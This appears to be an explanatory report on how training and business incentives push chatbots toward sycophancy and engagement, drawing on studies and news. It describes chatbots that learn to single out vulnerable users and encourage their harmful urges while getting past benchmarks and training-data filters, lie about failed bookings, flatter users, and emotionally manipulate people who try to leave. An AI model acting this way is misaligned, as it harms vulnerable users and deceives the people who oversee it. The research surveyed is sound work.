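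The advice setting comes closest to Russell's argument about recommender systems. The chatbot's words changed what the user did, the rating at the end of the conversation rewarded that change, and training reinforced the words that produced it. But Williams and colleagues built in the first two conditions by simulating users who enjoyed the harmful act and showed it in their ratings, which they acknowledge is unrealistic for most people.

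The paper's most important experiment dropped the assumption that all users reward bad advice. In its therapy conversations, most of the simulated users were independent and approved of sound advice. The rest were gullible or overly dependent on the chatbot, and approved when it encouraged their urges. Suppose two of 100 users are vulnerable. Giving everyone sound advice earns 98 thumbs-ups, and encouraging everyone's urges earns two. A chatbot that can tell the two groups apart and treat them differently earns all 100, so training rewards it for doing so.

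Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable, the chatbot learned to recognise them from their descriptions and encourage their harmful urges, while giving everyone else appropriate advice. In one example, the same model encouraged one user but not another, although the two conversations were almost identical except for the users' character traits. The result did not depend on words like "gullible", since other cues that correlated with the ratings also worked.

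Ordinary safety tests would probably miss such a chatbot, because they average over many prompts and few of them resemble what vulnerable users write. On public benchmarks for sycophancy and toxicity, the harmful models often scored about the same as the original model. When 2% of users were vulnerable, the scores did not differ.

The researchers also had a trained model write out its reasoning before it answered. This reasoning nearly always justified harmful advice as being for the user's own good, even when the facts made that hard to argue. Written reasoning may not reflect how a model actually reaches its answer, so this is weak evidence of anything like intent. Still, checking the reasoning for openly bad motives would not have caught the problem.

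### Safeguards that partly failed

One of the two remedies Williams and colleagues tried was to mix ordinary safety training into every round. This did little to reduce the harmful behaviour in therapy conversations, even when safety data made up 75% of the training data. But it improved the model's benchmark scores, which could make a company think it had solved the problem.

The other remedy was to use a second model, GPT-4o-mini, to filter out of the training data any conversations in which the chatbot had behaved harmfully. This often helped, but none of the four versions of the filter worked best in every setting. In the booking setting, it stopped the chatbot from claiming that failed bookings had succeeded, but the chatbot learned instead to discourage users from booking, for instance by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. The filter missed many of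 these remarks because each looked harmless. In the therapy setting, it caught most of the harmful conversations, but the borderline ones it missed were enough to teach the chatbot to behave harmfully.

How far these results apply to real people is uncertain. The simulated users consistently rated harmful answers highly, in settings chosen for that purpose. Williams and colleagues argue that this matters little if even a small fraction of real users would reward harmful answers, which seems likely. But the chatbot would also have to learn to identify those users. If only one message in a thousand gets a reaction, as at Meta, and people click for many reasons, the signal from a rare group could be too faint to learn from. A company with hundreds of millions of users might still collect enough reactions from that group.

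Later work with real users has not settled the matter. Meta's experiment mostly produced a change of tone, but its researchers looked at averages, broad categories of use and selected examples, which are unlikely to reveal bad behaviour towards a small group. Williams and colleagues also point to a study from about the same time by Wen and other researchers, which found that training on human feedback can teach a model to mislead its raters on factual and coding questions. Those were outside raters, about whom a model usually has no information, whereas a chatbot rated by its own users has much more information about them from the conversation.

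### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-documented case in a real product is an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees, describes how OpenAI chose the update. Engineers had built many candidate versions, and OpenAI gave a handful with the best scores for intelligence and safety to some users in an A/B test. Users preferred the responses of one version, known internally as HH, and were more likely to return to it daily, according to four employees.

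The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone then gave HH what the company calls a "vibe check". A team member told the Times that HH had felt off because it was too eager to keep conversations going and to validate users in exaggerated terms. The team set up a Slack channel to discuss the problem. OpenAI gives a milder account, in which some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was "slightly off" but nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy during hands-on testing. In both accounts, the company put the good test results ahead of the testers' doubts, a decision OpenAI later described as the wrong call.

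OpenAI completed the release on Friday, April 25. Users immediately complained that ChatGPT was flattering them absurdly. When one jokingly asked about opening a "soggy cereal cafe", it answered that the idea had potential. According to OpenAI, the model also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged people to act impulsively. The company changed ChatGPT's standing instructions late on Sunday to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

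OpenAI did not include a test for sycophancy in its pre-release checks, although it had discussed the risk for some time and had instructed the model, in published guidelines, to avoid such behaviour. Its competitor Anthropic had developed one in 2022.

The company and its employees differ somewhat on the cause. OpenAI's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, said the update had "focused too much on short-term feedback". A longer account a few days later listed several changes that may each have contributed, including the new reward for thumbs-up clicks, better use of memory and fresher data. OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the teams that examined HH found that training had given too much weight to conversations users liked.

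The new reward is unlikely to be the whole explanation. OpenAI went back to a version from late March, known as GG, which did not include the April changes. But Sam Altman, the chief executive, wrote that "the last couple of" updates had been too sycophantic, and Hill and Valentino-DeVries say that GG was one of them. Earlier versions may have learned from users' ratings in other ways, since OpenAI describes thumbs-up clicks as a normal part of teaching its models. Isolating the effect of the new reward would require training the same model with and without it, and OpenAI does not report such a comparison in either of its posts.

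The A/B test gives better evidence about selection. If users came back because of the flattery, the test would have favoured HH regardless of how it became sycophantic. Flattery is the likely reason they came back, but not a certain one, because HH differed from the other candidates in many ways. The result also raises a doubt about one of OpenAI's first proposed remedies, giving more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. If OpenAI measured that by whether users return, HH would have scored well on it too.

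OpenAI also made more direct changes. It promised to treat behavioural problems, such as deception or an unsuitable personality, as reasons to block a release even when A/B tests look good. It added tests for sycophancy, said it would give more weight to testers' impressions, and planned to let volunteers try some updates early. It also promised to publish known limitations even for small updates. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that GPT-5, which became the default model that August, was less validating and pushed back more against delusional ideas.

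### Competing for customers, votes and attention

People also use language models to write for an audience, and audiences reward persuasive messages much as users reward pleasant answers. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, to write sales pitches for real products, campaign statements for real candidates and social media posts about real news stories. For each task, the model wrote two messages, and 20 simulated people with different personalities chose between them. Training made each model more likely to write messages like the one the majority chose. In the version shown in the table, the model also learned to predict the audience's comments.

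The table shows the share of contests that the trained model won against its original version, where 50% would mean no improvement. It also shows the share of messages that GPT-4o flagged as misrepresenting a product or spreading disinformation.

| Task and model | Contests won | Flagged before training | Flagged after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Qwen | 50.5% | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales, Llama | 55.9% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
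| Elections, Qwen | 53.0% | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections, Llama | 54.9% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media, Qwen | 57.5% | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media, Llama | 52.4% | 7.8% | 5.5% |

Dishonesty usually rose, even though the models were instructed to stay truthful. Populist language in campaign statements and encouragement of unsafe behaviour in posts also increased. But most of the absolute changes are small. The paper's most striking figure, a 188.6% rise in disinformation, is Qwen's increase from 1.7% to 4.8% of posts. Llama's posts became more accurate and slightly more popular, so gaining popularity doesn't always require more falsehood.

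The paper's summary also pairs a 6.3% gain in sales with a 14% rise in deceptive marketing, but the two numbers come from different training methods. The method that gained 6.3 percentage points raised deception by 5.7%, from 2.28% to 2.41% of pitches.

The examples suggest a fairly innocent explanation for part of the increase. Audiences may like specific details, and a model that supplies more of them will get more of them wrong. One original sales pitch for a watch did not mention the case material, while the trained model's pitch called it silicone, which was not in the product description. An original post about a bombing gave no death toll, while the trained model's post put it at 80 when the source reported at least 78. Such errors mislead readers just the same, but a developer might be able to fix them by checking facts without giving up much persuasiveness.

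El and Zou tested one result on real people by showing them pairs of product descriptions, one written by Llama before training and one after. Participants preferred the trained model's version in 520 of 925 cases (56%), so what the model learned about persuading a simulated audience also worked on real people, at least for selling. El and Zou didn't test whether false claims caused this preference.

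### How sycophantic are current models?

Results from GPT-4o and Llama 3 are weak evidence about today's chatbots, and even some recent papers test old models. *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (Jittham, 2026) tested whether six models from 2024 and 2025 could identify genuine hotel reviews. When the user insisted on the opposite answer, the models abandoned a correct judgement in 13% to 27.5% of trials, depending on the model. Asking "Are you sure?" changed 4% to 11% of answers. The paper's figures are not fully consistent. On average, models went from right to wrong in 19.4% of trials and from wrong to right in 6.1%, which should have lowered accuracy by about 13 percentage points, but the reported drop is 6.3.

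*Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (Huang and Zhang, 2026) tested eleven models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra. Each model first judged whether somebody's action in a short story was morally wrong or acceptable. Huang and Zhang then added one line of pushback from the user and asked for the verdict again. Because models sometimes change their answers anyway, Huang and Zhang also asked again without the pushback and subtracted those changes. The table shows how many percentage points two kinds of pushback added to the reversal rate in four of the models.

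| Model | User states the opposite view | User mildly questions the answer |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | +38.1 | +4.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | +25.5 | +4.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | +13.1 | +21.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | +2.9 | +15.2 |

Claude Opus 5 hardly moved. Sycophancy therefore persists in some recent models but is not inevitable. The table also shows why one score per model can mislead. Sonnet 4.6 would rank as far steadier than Sonnet 5 in a test where users state an opinion, but as less steady in one where users only express doubt. Across ten of the models, the two rankings were almost uncorrelated.

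The effect also varies widely by question. Most of the stories were easy for the models, which gave the same verdict each time they were asked. On the ten stories where Sonnet 5's own verdicts were most divided, a user's contrary opinion raised its rate of reversal by 92 percentage points, compared with 25.5 overall. A user who gives an opinion on a real dilemma is more likely to change the model's verdict than the average suggests.

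The stories have no agreed right answers, so changing a verdict isn't necessarily a mistake. Huang and Zhang therefore gave six of the models arithmetic problems as well. Sonnet 4.6 showed new working in 15% of replies without pushback and in 70% to 91% of replies to most kinds of polite pushback. Of those recalculations, 85% to 94% ended on the correct answer. When a user stated a contrary opinion, Haiku 4.5 usually gave in without showing any working, and it abandoned correct answers more readily than wrong ones.

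Nine of the eleven models ran with visible reasoning turned off, so users may get steadier results with it on. The study also compares finished products, whose makers rarely publish which rewards they used, so it can't show whether Haiku 4.5 gives way because of training on users' approval, or whether Opus 5 holds firm because Anthropic trained it differently.

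## Are chatbots designed to keep people talking?

A chatbot that ends every answer with a question may have learned to do so in training, or the company may have tested several versions and released the one that people used most. The app around the model can also hold people's attention, for example with rewards for logging in every day. Anyone with an account can inspect the app, but outsiders know very little about training, and most of what they know about what companies measure comes from journalists' interviews with staff.

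### What training rewards

Chai's early chatbot is still the clearest case of a company choosing replies to make conversations longer. No leading AI company seems to have published anything similar about its main chatbot.

The evidence about ChatGPT's training concerns users' approval. *Sam Altman’s Sprint to Correct OpenAI’s Direction and Fend Off Google*, by ziyunli, quotes a Wall Street Journal report that GPT-4o learned from comparisons in which users chose the better of two responses. ChatGPT showed users such pairs millions of times a day, and staff called the method LUPO, for "local user preference optimization". Early versions trained heavily on these choices did little better on internal tests of science and reasoning. But users liked the model, so engineers kept using the choices to train later updates, despite warnings from some colleagues.

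People can prefer one response to another without wanting a longer conversation. If they tend to prefer responses that end with a friendly question, training on their choices will produce more of these questions, though this is an inference. Meta's training on Love reactions instead produced fewer questions and more goodbyes.

### What companies count

There is better evidence about how OpenAI tracks usage. Nick Turley, who runs ChatGPT, told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that in early 2023 the company hired an audience measurement firm to track how often people used the chatbot each hour, day, week and month. This was controversial among staff, who had previously judged their work by whether a demonstration impressed people, and some asked why usage mattered. By April 2025 the rate at which people returned each day or week had become an important measure, and the sycophantic GPT-4o update won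 its A/B test partly because it did well on it.

In October 2025 Turley declared a "Code Orange". He told employees that OpenAI was under more competitive pressure than ever and that the new, safer version of ChatGPT wasn't connecting with users. He linked to a memo whose goals included increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year.

The 5% goal for daily users shows what managers wanted, but not how anyone tried to achieve it. A company can gain daily users with a faster model or a useful new feature as well as with a clingier chatbot. But if people use a safer model less, the goal gives staff a reason to make it less cautious. That same month, Altman said that ChatGPT could be more of a friend again, and users can now choose its personality. No published evidence links that decision to the 5% goal.

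OpenAI wrote in *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) that it cares more about whether people leave having done what they came for than about time spent or clicks. It said it also checks whether they return daily, weekly or monthly. A company can therefore pursue more daily users without contradicting such a statement about time spent.

Growth matters to OpenAI for reasons beyond advertising. OpenAI's *A business that scales with the value of intelligence* describes a cycle in which wider use brings in revenue, which helps pay for better models. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Misses Its Own User and Sales Goals, WSJ Reports* (2026) relays that ChatGPT missed the company's target of a billion weekly users by the end of 2025 and that keeping subscribers remained a challenge.

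Two people told The Washington Post that Elon Musk promoted a metric called "user active seconds" in meeting after meeting (*Elon Musk’s xAI mission tried to boost users*). The metric recorded how long people spent talking to Grok, the chatbot made by his company xAI. xAI also released sexualised AI companions as part of its effort to make Grok more popular. It is unclear whether the metric affected how xAI trained Grok.

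### How companion apps respond to a goodbye

Companion apps provide the most direct evidence of chatbots trying to stop people from leaving. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) first checked whether people say goodbye to chatbots. They did in 11.5% to 23% of conversations across three datasets, and in more than half of some of the longest conversations.

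The researchers then tested six popular apps, with GPT-4o writing the user's side. After four exchanges, they sent a farewell such as "I think I'll log off now" and recorded the reply. They did this 200 times per app and had two people check each reply for emotional manipulation.

| App | Replies that used manipulation |
|---|---|
| PolyBuzz | 59% |
| Talkie | 57% |
| Replika | 31% |
| Character.ai | 26.5% |
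| Chai | 13.5% |
| Flourish | 0% |

The study's main figure of 37% is the average for the first five apps. Including Flourish, a mental wellness app, would lower it to 31%. About a third of the manipulative replies suggested the user was leaving too soon, and a fifth implied that leaving would hurt the chatbot. Others pressed the user to answer a question, hinted at something worth staying for, or described physically holding the user back.

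To test whether these tactics work, De Freitas and colleagues had 1,161 American adults talk to a chatbot for 15 minutes and then say goodbye. The chatbot answered with either a neutral farewell or one of five manipulative replies, chosen at random, and participants could stay for up to ten more minutes. In a separate experiment, 1,137 people read one such exchange from an invented app and rated how likely they would be to stop using the app.

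| Reply to the farewell | Messages sent afterwards | Seconds spent afterwards | Intention to quit the app (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral goodbye | 0.23 | 16 | 46 |
| There is one more thing to say | 3.60 | 98 | 43 |
| The chatbot grabs the user's arm | 1.59 | 63 | 74 |
| The user hasn't given an answer | 1.46 | 55 | 60 |
| The user is leaving too soon | 0.98 | 43 | 48 |
| The chatbot exists only for the user | 0.93 | 42 | 70 |

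The most effective tactic was to hint at one more thing to say, which increased messages by up to 14 times, the paper's headline result. The multiple is so large because people who got a neutral goodbye sent almost no messages. In absolute terms, the hint added about three messages and 80 seconds.

People who sent extra messages did not necessarily want to stay. The researchers read 250 of the conversations that continued after a manipulative reply, and in 75% of them the participant repeated that they were leaving. Many were just being polite. Curiosity accounted for part of the hint's effect, and anger was associated with extra messages after every tactic, but enjoyment explained none of the increase. In another experiment, the hint worked as well after five minutes of conversation as after 15.

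People who read the needier and more coercive replies were more likely to say they would quit the app and warn others about it, and to think the company deserved to be sued. The hint had none of these effects, although people rated it as more manipulative than the neutral goodbye. A company that monitored only complaints and cancellations would probably notice the harm from needy or coercive replies but miss the harm from hints.

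The participants were paid and said goodbye when the researchers told them to, so the effect may be smaller on people who have their own reason to leave, such as needing to sleep. The experiments also didn't measure whether anyone came back the next day.

De Freitas and colleagues do not know whether developers trained or instructed the chatbots to use these tactics, or whether the tactics are a side effect of training on something else. The differences between apps don't answer the question. Chai is known to have selected replies to lengthen conversations, yet it had the lowest rate of the five. Its system may have changed since 2023, however. On Character.ai, the researchers talked to popular characters, many of which other users had created, and some of those users may have deliberately written a possessive partner. Flourish shows that a companion app can let people leave without using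 these tactics.

### Teasers, streaks and reminders to take a break

Researchers call design choices that deceive or manipulate users "dark patterns". *Dark Patterns in AI Chatbots* (Joshi, Adjagbodjou and Luria, 2026), a report from the Center for Democracy and Technology, an American civil liberties group, lists 37 that could apply to chatbots. The report draws them from earlier research on websites, games and social media and sorts them into five groups: collecting personal data, misleading people, prolonging use, faking an emotional connection, and pressing people to spend money.

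One example is the "streak" on Replika, which rewards users for logging in on consecutive days. Users can spend the rewards on clothes for their companion or furniture for its room. Another example is the teaser ChatGPT used when it ended one answer by offering to reveal something if the user wanted to know, much like the hint that worked so well in the farewell experiment.

The third example is a reminder that OpenAI added to ChatGPT to help people stop. It appears during long sessions and suggests taking a break. Joshi and colleagues point out that the button for continuing is large and black and reads "Keep chatting", while the other option is plain text that reads "This was helpful", which doesn't clearly offer a way to stop. A company that cared only about time spent probably wouldn't add such a reminder, but this design may weaken its effect. OpenAI could test this by showing different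 buttons to randomly chosen users.

The list shows what could go wrong but doesn't measure how common each pattern is. Joshi and colleagues say they have no evidence that companies exploit users at vulnerable moments, and that nobody has yet seen a chatbot demand payment to avoid deleting a user's memories. Some of their examples also look like good service. When someone asked about feng shui-style furniture, ChatGPT and Claude asked for the room's dimensions. Joshi and colleagues count this as drawing out personal data, but accept that such questions can be helpful.

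Joshi and colleagues add that some patterns may emerge from a model's behaviour without anyone intending them. But somebody has to decide on a streak's reward and build it, so features like this are firmer evidence of deliberate design than anything a chatbot writes.

Follow-up questions are harder to interpret. Joshi and colleagues found that both ChatGPT and Claude often end replies with one. Claude carries no advertising, so advertising can't be the whole explanation. OpenAI has also reduced follow-up questions in some cases. GPT-5.5 Instant, which became ChatGPT's default model in May 2026, avoids unnecessary ones when people want casual advice, according to Axios' *OpenAI makes default ChatGPT more personal* (2026).

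### Advertising in ChatGPT

OpenAI announced in January 2026 that it planned to show advertisements in ChatGPT (*Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT*, 2026). It promised to label ads clearly, keep them separate from answers and never let them influence what ChatGPT writes. It also said, "We do not optimize for time spent in ChatGPT."

OpenAI began testing ads in ChatGPT on February 9 with American adults on the free plan and the cheapest paid plan. *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (OpenAI, 2026) explains that the company matches ads to the topic of the conversation, the user's past chats and their earlier reactions to ads, so someone looking for recipes might see an ad for a grocery delivery service. The company keeps ads away from sensitive topics such as mental health. *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads* (Osmundson, 2026) describes how, by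 October, the system was interpreting what a user wanted over several turns of a conversation and running auctions between advertisers.

OpenAI's ad business has grown quickly. In August, OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) reported ad revenue at a rate of $1 billion a year and ads in more than 40 countries. ChatGPT had 1.2 billion weekly users by October, according to OpenAI's *Building advertising for the way people use AI* (2026).

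Zoë Hitzig, a researcher who had helped shape how OpenAI built and priced its models, resigned in the week the test began. In a New York Times essay republished by DT Next, Hitzig wrote that ads are not unethical in themselves and that the first ones would probably follow the company's rules. Hitzig worries that ad revenue will create strong incentives to override those rules later, and compares OpenAI to Facebook, which promised users control over their data and a vote on its policies, then gradually abandoned both. People have also told ChatGPT about their illnesses, relationships and religious beliefs, partly because they thought it had no hidden agenda, and advertisers could profit from that openness.

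Hitzig also argues that OpenAI's principles may already be eroding, because it reportedly optimises for daily users, "likely by encouraging the model to be more flattering". The claim that OpenAI aims to increase daily users is well supported. But the evidence from the GPT-4o update is that OpenAI selected a flattering version after users returned to it more, not that it set out to make the model flatter people. Hitzig proposes making businesses subsidise free access, giving an independent board binding power over the use of conversations for ads, or placing users' data in a trust that must act in their interests.

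A column in Advisor Perspectives (2026) also predicts that OpenAI will find its promise about time harder to keep than its other promises about ads. Outside figures so far show no sign that the company has broken it. Digiday's *Why OpenAI's ad business is still a work in progress* cites an estimate by the analytics firm Apptopia that daily time per active user fell 18.3%, from 25.2 minutes on March 2 to 20.6 on May 11. Among the most active tenth of users, it fell 14.5%.

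The drop is weak evidence about OpenAI's aims, because a company can try to increase time spent and fail. New users who visit only briefly would also lower the average, though they are less likely to explain the drop among the heaviest users. GPT-5.5 Instant's shorter exchanges can't explain most of the drop, because that model came out only six days before the period ended. Digiday also found no direct link between the drop and the ads.

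Anthropic, which earns its money from subscriptions and contracts with businesses, decided against advertising. Its *Claude is a space to think* gives the example of a user who mentions having trouble sleeping. A chatbot with no ads would look for the cause, while one funded by ads would also have a reason to look for something to sell. Anthropic argues that even ads kept separate from the answers would encourage a company to get users to stay longer and return more often, although the most useful conversation might be a short one. It says it would explain its reasons if it had to revisit the decision. Hitzig notes that this choice is easier for a company with a small fraction of ChatGPT's users and a different source of revenue.

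### Who pays for a long conversation?

Every chatbot reply uses computing power, so long conversations cost the company money. This is one reason companies limit how many messages people can send. OpenAI lets people on the free plan turn off ads in exchange for fewer daily messages, which would make little sense if it wanted everyone to talk for as long as possible.

Whether a long conversation is worth the cost depends on how the company earns its money. Suppose each reply costs the company half a cent. Digiday reports a forecast by the research company eMarketer that ChatGPT will earn 0.2 cents in advertising per query in 2026 and 4.1 cents by 2030. The table compares the monthly profit from one user at those rates with the profit from a $20 subscription.

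| Replies in a month | $20 subscription | Ads at 0.2 cents a reply | Ads at 4.1 cents a reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | $19.50 | −$0.30 | $3.60 |
| 1,000 | $15.00 | −$3.00 | $36.00 |

A subscription company earns most from customers who rarely use the product, but people cancel subscriptions they don't use. The extra 900 replies are worth their $4.50 cost if they persuade the customer to stay for another month. The company therefore has reason to want customers to make a habit of returning, but less reason to prolong any particular conversation.

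Extra conversation loses money at 0.2 cents a reply but is very profitable at 4.1 cents. If the forecast is roughly right, the incentive to keep people talking will be much stronger in 2030 than it was when OpenAI made its promise. However, eMarketer also expects annual revenue per user to rise from $3.50 to $60. Dividing by revenue per query gives about 1,750 queries per user in 2026 and 1,460 in 2030, so the forecast growth comes from earning more on each query, not from more queries per user.

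That would make steering people towards purchases more tempting than prolonging their chats. Most advertisers on ChatGPT already pay for clicks or bid for outcomes such as sales, so a short conversation about buying a mattress can be worth more than an hour-long one about philosophy. Unlike its promise about time, OpenAI's promise to keep ads from influencing answers covers this risk. Researchers could partly check that promise by asking the same questions from accounts with and without ads.

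Companion apps have a stronger reason than assistants to prolong conversations, because the conversation is what they sell. An assistant has done its job once a spreadsheet works, but a conversation with a friend or partner has no obvious end. According to De Freitas and colleagues, companion apps have sessions as long as those of games but eventually lose many of their users. They earn money from subscriptions, in-app purchases and advertising. Ads alone don't explain the manipulative farewells, since PolyBuzz, Talkie and Chai all carried ads but had rates of 59%, 57% and 13.5% respectively.

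### Does a return visit show that a chatbot is useful?

OpenAI says it watches return visits because they show that ChatGPT is "useful enough to come back to". This is partly right, since people have other chatbots to choose from and tend to abandon a tool that wastes their time. Counting return visits also discourages some crude tactics, such as pleading with users to keep talking, which may gain a few messages that night but lose the user a week later. Chai's experiment suggested that the replies that prolong a chat are not always the ones that bring people back.

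But people also return when a chatbot has failed to solve their problem. Suppose 100 people ask each of two chatbots about a faulty printer. One chatbot fixes it for 80 of them and the other for 40, and everyone whose printer still doesn't work comes back the next day. The better chatbot has a return rate of 20% and the worse one 60%. Over several months, people would probably bring more new problems to the better chatbot, so monthly figures are more informative than daily ones, but the Code Orange memo set a goal for daily users.

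OpenAI accepts a similar argument about time, writing that "less time in the product is a sign it worked". A visit that someone no longer needs to make can also be a sign that the product worked.

Flattery and attachment are also reasons to return to a chatbot, as the GPT-4o update suggests in the case of flattery. Joshi and colleagues quote someone who described the retirement of GPT-4o as "a slow motion death of a 2-year bond". Someone that attached to a chatbot might use it every day, pay for it and sincerely call it useful. Judged by usage figures and subscription renewals, the chatbot would be a success whether the relationship was helping the person or making them lonelier.

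## Do agreeable and engaging chatbots harm their users?

The best evidence on whether chatbots harm people comes from randomised experiments, which mostly find small average effects, some good and some bad. The most alarming reports, of delusions and suicides, describe individual cases, which are much weaker evidence that the chatbot caused the harm.

### Advice that takes the user's side

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) measured how often eleven models, including GPT-4o and versions of Claude and Gemini, endorsed what a user had done or planned to do. The study used 3,027 requests for advice, 6,560 statements about harmful acts such as forging a signature, and 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly in a dispute. The forum had judged the poster to be in the wrong in all 2,000 posts,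 but the models sided with the poster in 51% of them. The models also endorsed 47% of the harmful acts.

Overall, the paper reports that models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did. This seems to mean 49 percentage points, because the human rate for the Reddit posts was zero, and nothing can be 49% more than zero. On the requests for advice, people endorsed the action 39% of the time, which would put the models at about 87%. These rates count only answers that clearly took a side. For the median model, only 885 of the 3,027 answers to requests for advice did so, which means most answers apparently neither endorsed nor criticised the user.

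Three experiments with 2,405 American participants tested how such endorsement affects people. In two of them, participants imagined being the person in the wrong in one of four Reddit disputes and read a reply that either took their side or didn't. In the third, participants discussed a conflict from their own lives with a sycophantic or a critical chatbot. The table shows how much the sycophantic version changed participants' average ratings on a seven-point scale, compared with the critical one.

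| Experiment | Belief that they were right | Willingness to repair the relationship |
|---|---|---|
| Imagined dispute, warm or machine-like reply | +2.04 | −1.45 |
| Imagined dispute, reply labelled as human or AI | +1.53 | −1.03 |
| Live chat about a real conflict | +1.04 | −0.49 |

The tone of the reply and the label made no significant difference to either rating, so telling people that they are talking to an AI probably wouldn't protect them. When participants wrote to the other person, 75% apologised or admitted fault after a critical reply, compared with 50% after a sycophantic one. Yet participants rated the sycophantic replies 9% to 15% higher in quality and said they were more likely to come back for advice. If a company trains a chatbot on its users' approval, these reactions can make it more sycophantic.

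It is less certain that the participants were worse off. In the live chats, nobody established who had been at fault, and participants who were in the right may have had nothing to apologise for.

### Compared with what?

The researcher Ben Tappin objects more broadly, in *Are AI Chatbots Harmful or Beneficial?*, that the effect of using a chatbot depends on what the person would have done otherwise. In one of the experiments, the researchers instructed the critical chatbot to regard the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". Few people thinking about a quarrel would otherwise consult such a critic. They would more likely talk to a partner or a friend, who might take their side as readily as a sycophantic chatbot does. The 49% figure has the same limitation, because the human answers came from advice columnists and strangers on Reddit.

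Suppose someone's willingness to make peace would be 5.0 out of 7 after talking to the critical chatbot, 4.5 after talking to the sycophantic one and 4.3 after talking to a loyal friend. The sycophantic chatbot is then harmful compared with the critical one but beneficial compared with the friend. The experiments compared only the two chatbots.

How much this matters depends on the question. Judging whether the spread of chatbots is bad for people's relationships requires a comparison with the friend. But a company deciding what to release is choosing between a more and a less sycophantic chatbot, and Cheng and colleagues made roughly the right comparison for that decision. A neutral chatbot would have been a better comparison than one that condemns its users, which no company would release, but they left it out because people often took neutral replies as approval.

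### Three weeks of agreement

*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* reports five experiments and includes a neutral chatbot, made by having a second model remove any validating language from the replies. In the longest experiment, the researchers assigned 1,364 American adults to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot, or to no chatbot. Those with a chatbot discussed personal matters with it twelve times over three weeks.

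People with the sycophantic chatbot rated their satisfaction with their real-world social life at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 for those with the neutral one, though they spent no less time with other people. They also became nearly as inclined to take a personal problem to the chatbot as to close friends and family. The researchers suggest that people judge their friends against the chatbot. Participants felt less understood by the chatbot than by the people in their lives, by 0.56 points with the neutral chatbot and 0.13 points with the sycophantic one. In a shorter experiment, people who had just talked to the sycophantic chatbot expected it to take more effort to get someone close to them to understand the same problem.

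These effects are small, and satisfaction was only an exploratory measure. The group without a chatbot did not fill in the weekly surveys that measured satisfaction, so it is unclear whether the sycophantic chatbot lowered it or the neutral one raised it. Mood was about the same with all three chatbots.

The researchers also tested 1,099 people and found that, compared with the neutral chatbot, a single conversation with the sycophantic one did not make people blame the other person in a conflict more or make them less willing to see the other side. This supports Tappin's suspicion that part of the difference in the *Science* experiments arose because the critical chatbot made people more contrite, although the two studies asked different questions.

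When 500 people tried all three chatbots without labels, 54.6% most wanted to keep using the sycophantic one. They tended to say it understood them best, not that its advice was the most useful. Letting users choose a chatbot's personality is therefore unlikely to reduce sycophancy much.

### A month of daily conversation

In a longer trial of ordinary use, researchers at MIT and OpenAI had 981 people use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*). They randomly assigned each person both a format (text, a neutral voice or a more expressive "engaging" voice) and a topic (personal, impersonal or anything they liked).

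With time spent held constant, people who used either voice ended the month slightly less lonely and less emotionally dependent on the chatbot than people who typed. Those assigned personal topics ended slightly lonelier but less dependent than those who chose their own. The effects on loneliness were tiny, with regression coefficients of 0.04 or less. People used the engaging voice for 6.2 minutes a day, compared with 4.4 for text, and on average they did no worse. So a design that people use for longer is not always more harmful. However, the voice itself affected how long people talked, so holding time constant partly undoes the benefit of random assignment.

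The trial's finding about heavy use is correlational, because participants chose how long to talk to ChatGPT. Those who spent more time with it each day ended the month lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable, even after the researchers adjusted for their loneliness, dependence and sociability at the start. But someone whose partner left them in the second week might become lonelier and also talk to ChatGPT more, which would produce the same correlation. The trial also had no group without a chatbot, and Fang and colleagues point out that holidays or the season could explain why loneliness and socialising both fell slightly over the month.

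The results still led OpenAI's safety researchers to suggest prompting people in very long sessions to take a break. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, some people at the company thought the study was too small and not rigorous enough, and the company didn't act on the suggestion until months later, after reports of severe harm to some users.

A British trial compared five versions of the same chatbot, ranging from cold and formal to very warm. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) identified a pattern in the model's internal activity that corresponds to seeking a relationship, then added or subtracted it to make the five versions. Each of the 2,028 adults in the trial talked to one version every weekday for four weeks.

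In the first conversation, people found the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth, the difference had fallen to 4 points. A company that judges a chatbot by single conversations will therefore overestimate how much people will like a warm one. But attachment did not fade. Users of the warm versions felt 6 points sadder when conversations ended, and this sadness grew over the month. Attachment was strongest with a moderately warm version, and the typical model released in 2025 was only a little cooler than that.

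Warmth had no detectable effect on emotional health, a combined measure of depression, anxiety and general wellbeing. The estimated effect was zero, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.05 to 0.05 standard deviations. People assigned to discuss emotional topics ended the month with slightly worse emotional health than those assigned to discuss politics (by 0.06 standard deviations). But the emotional-topics group did no worse than a separate group who had talked to the model only once, so the difference may reflect a missed benefit more than harm from the emotional conversations.

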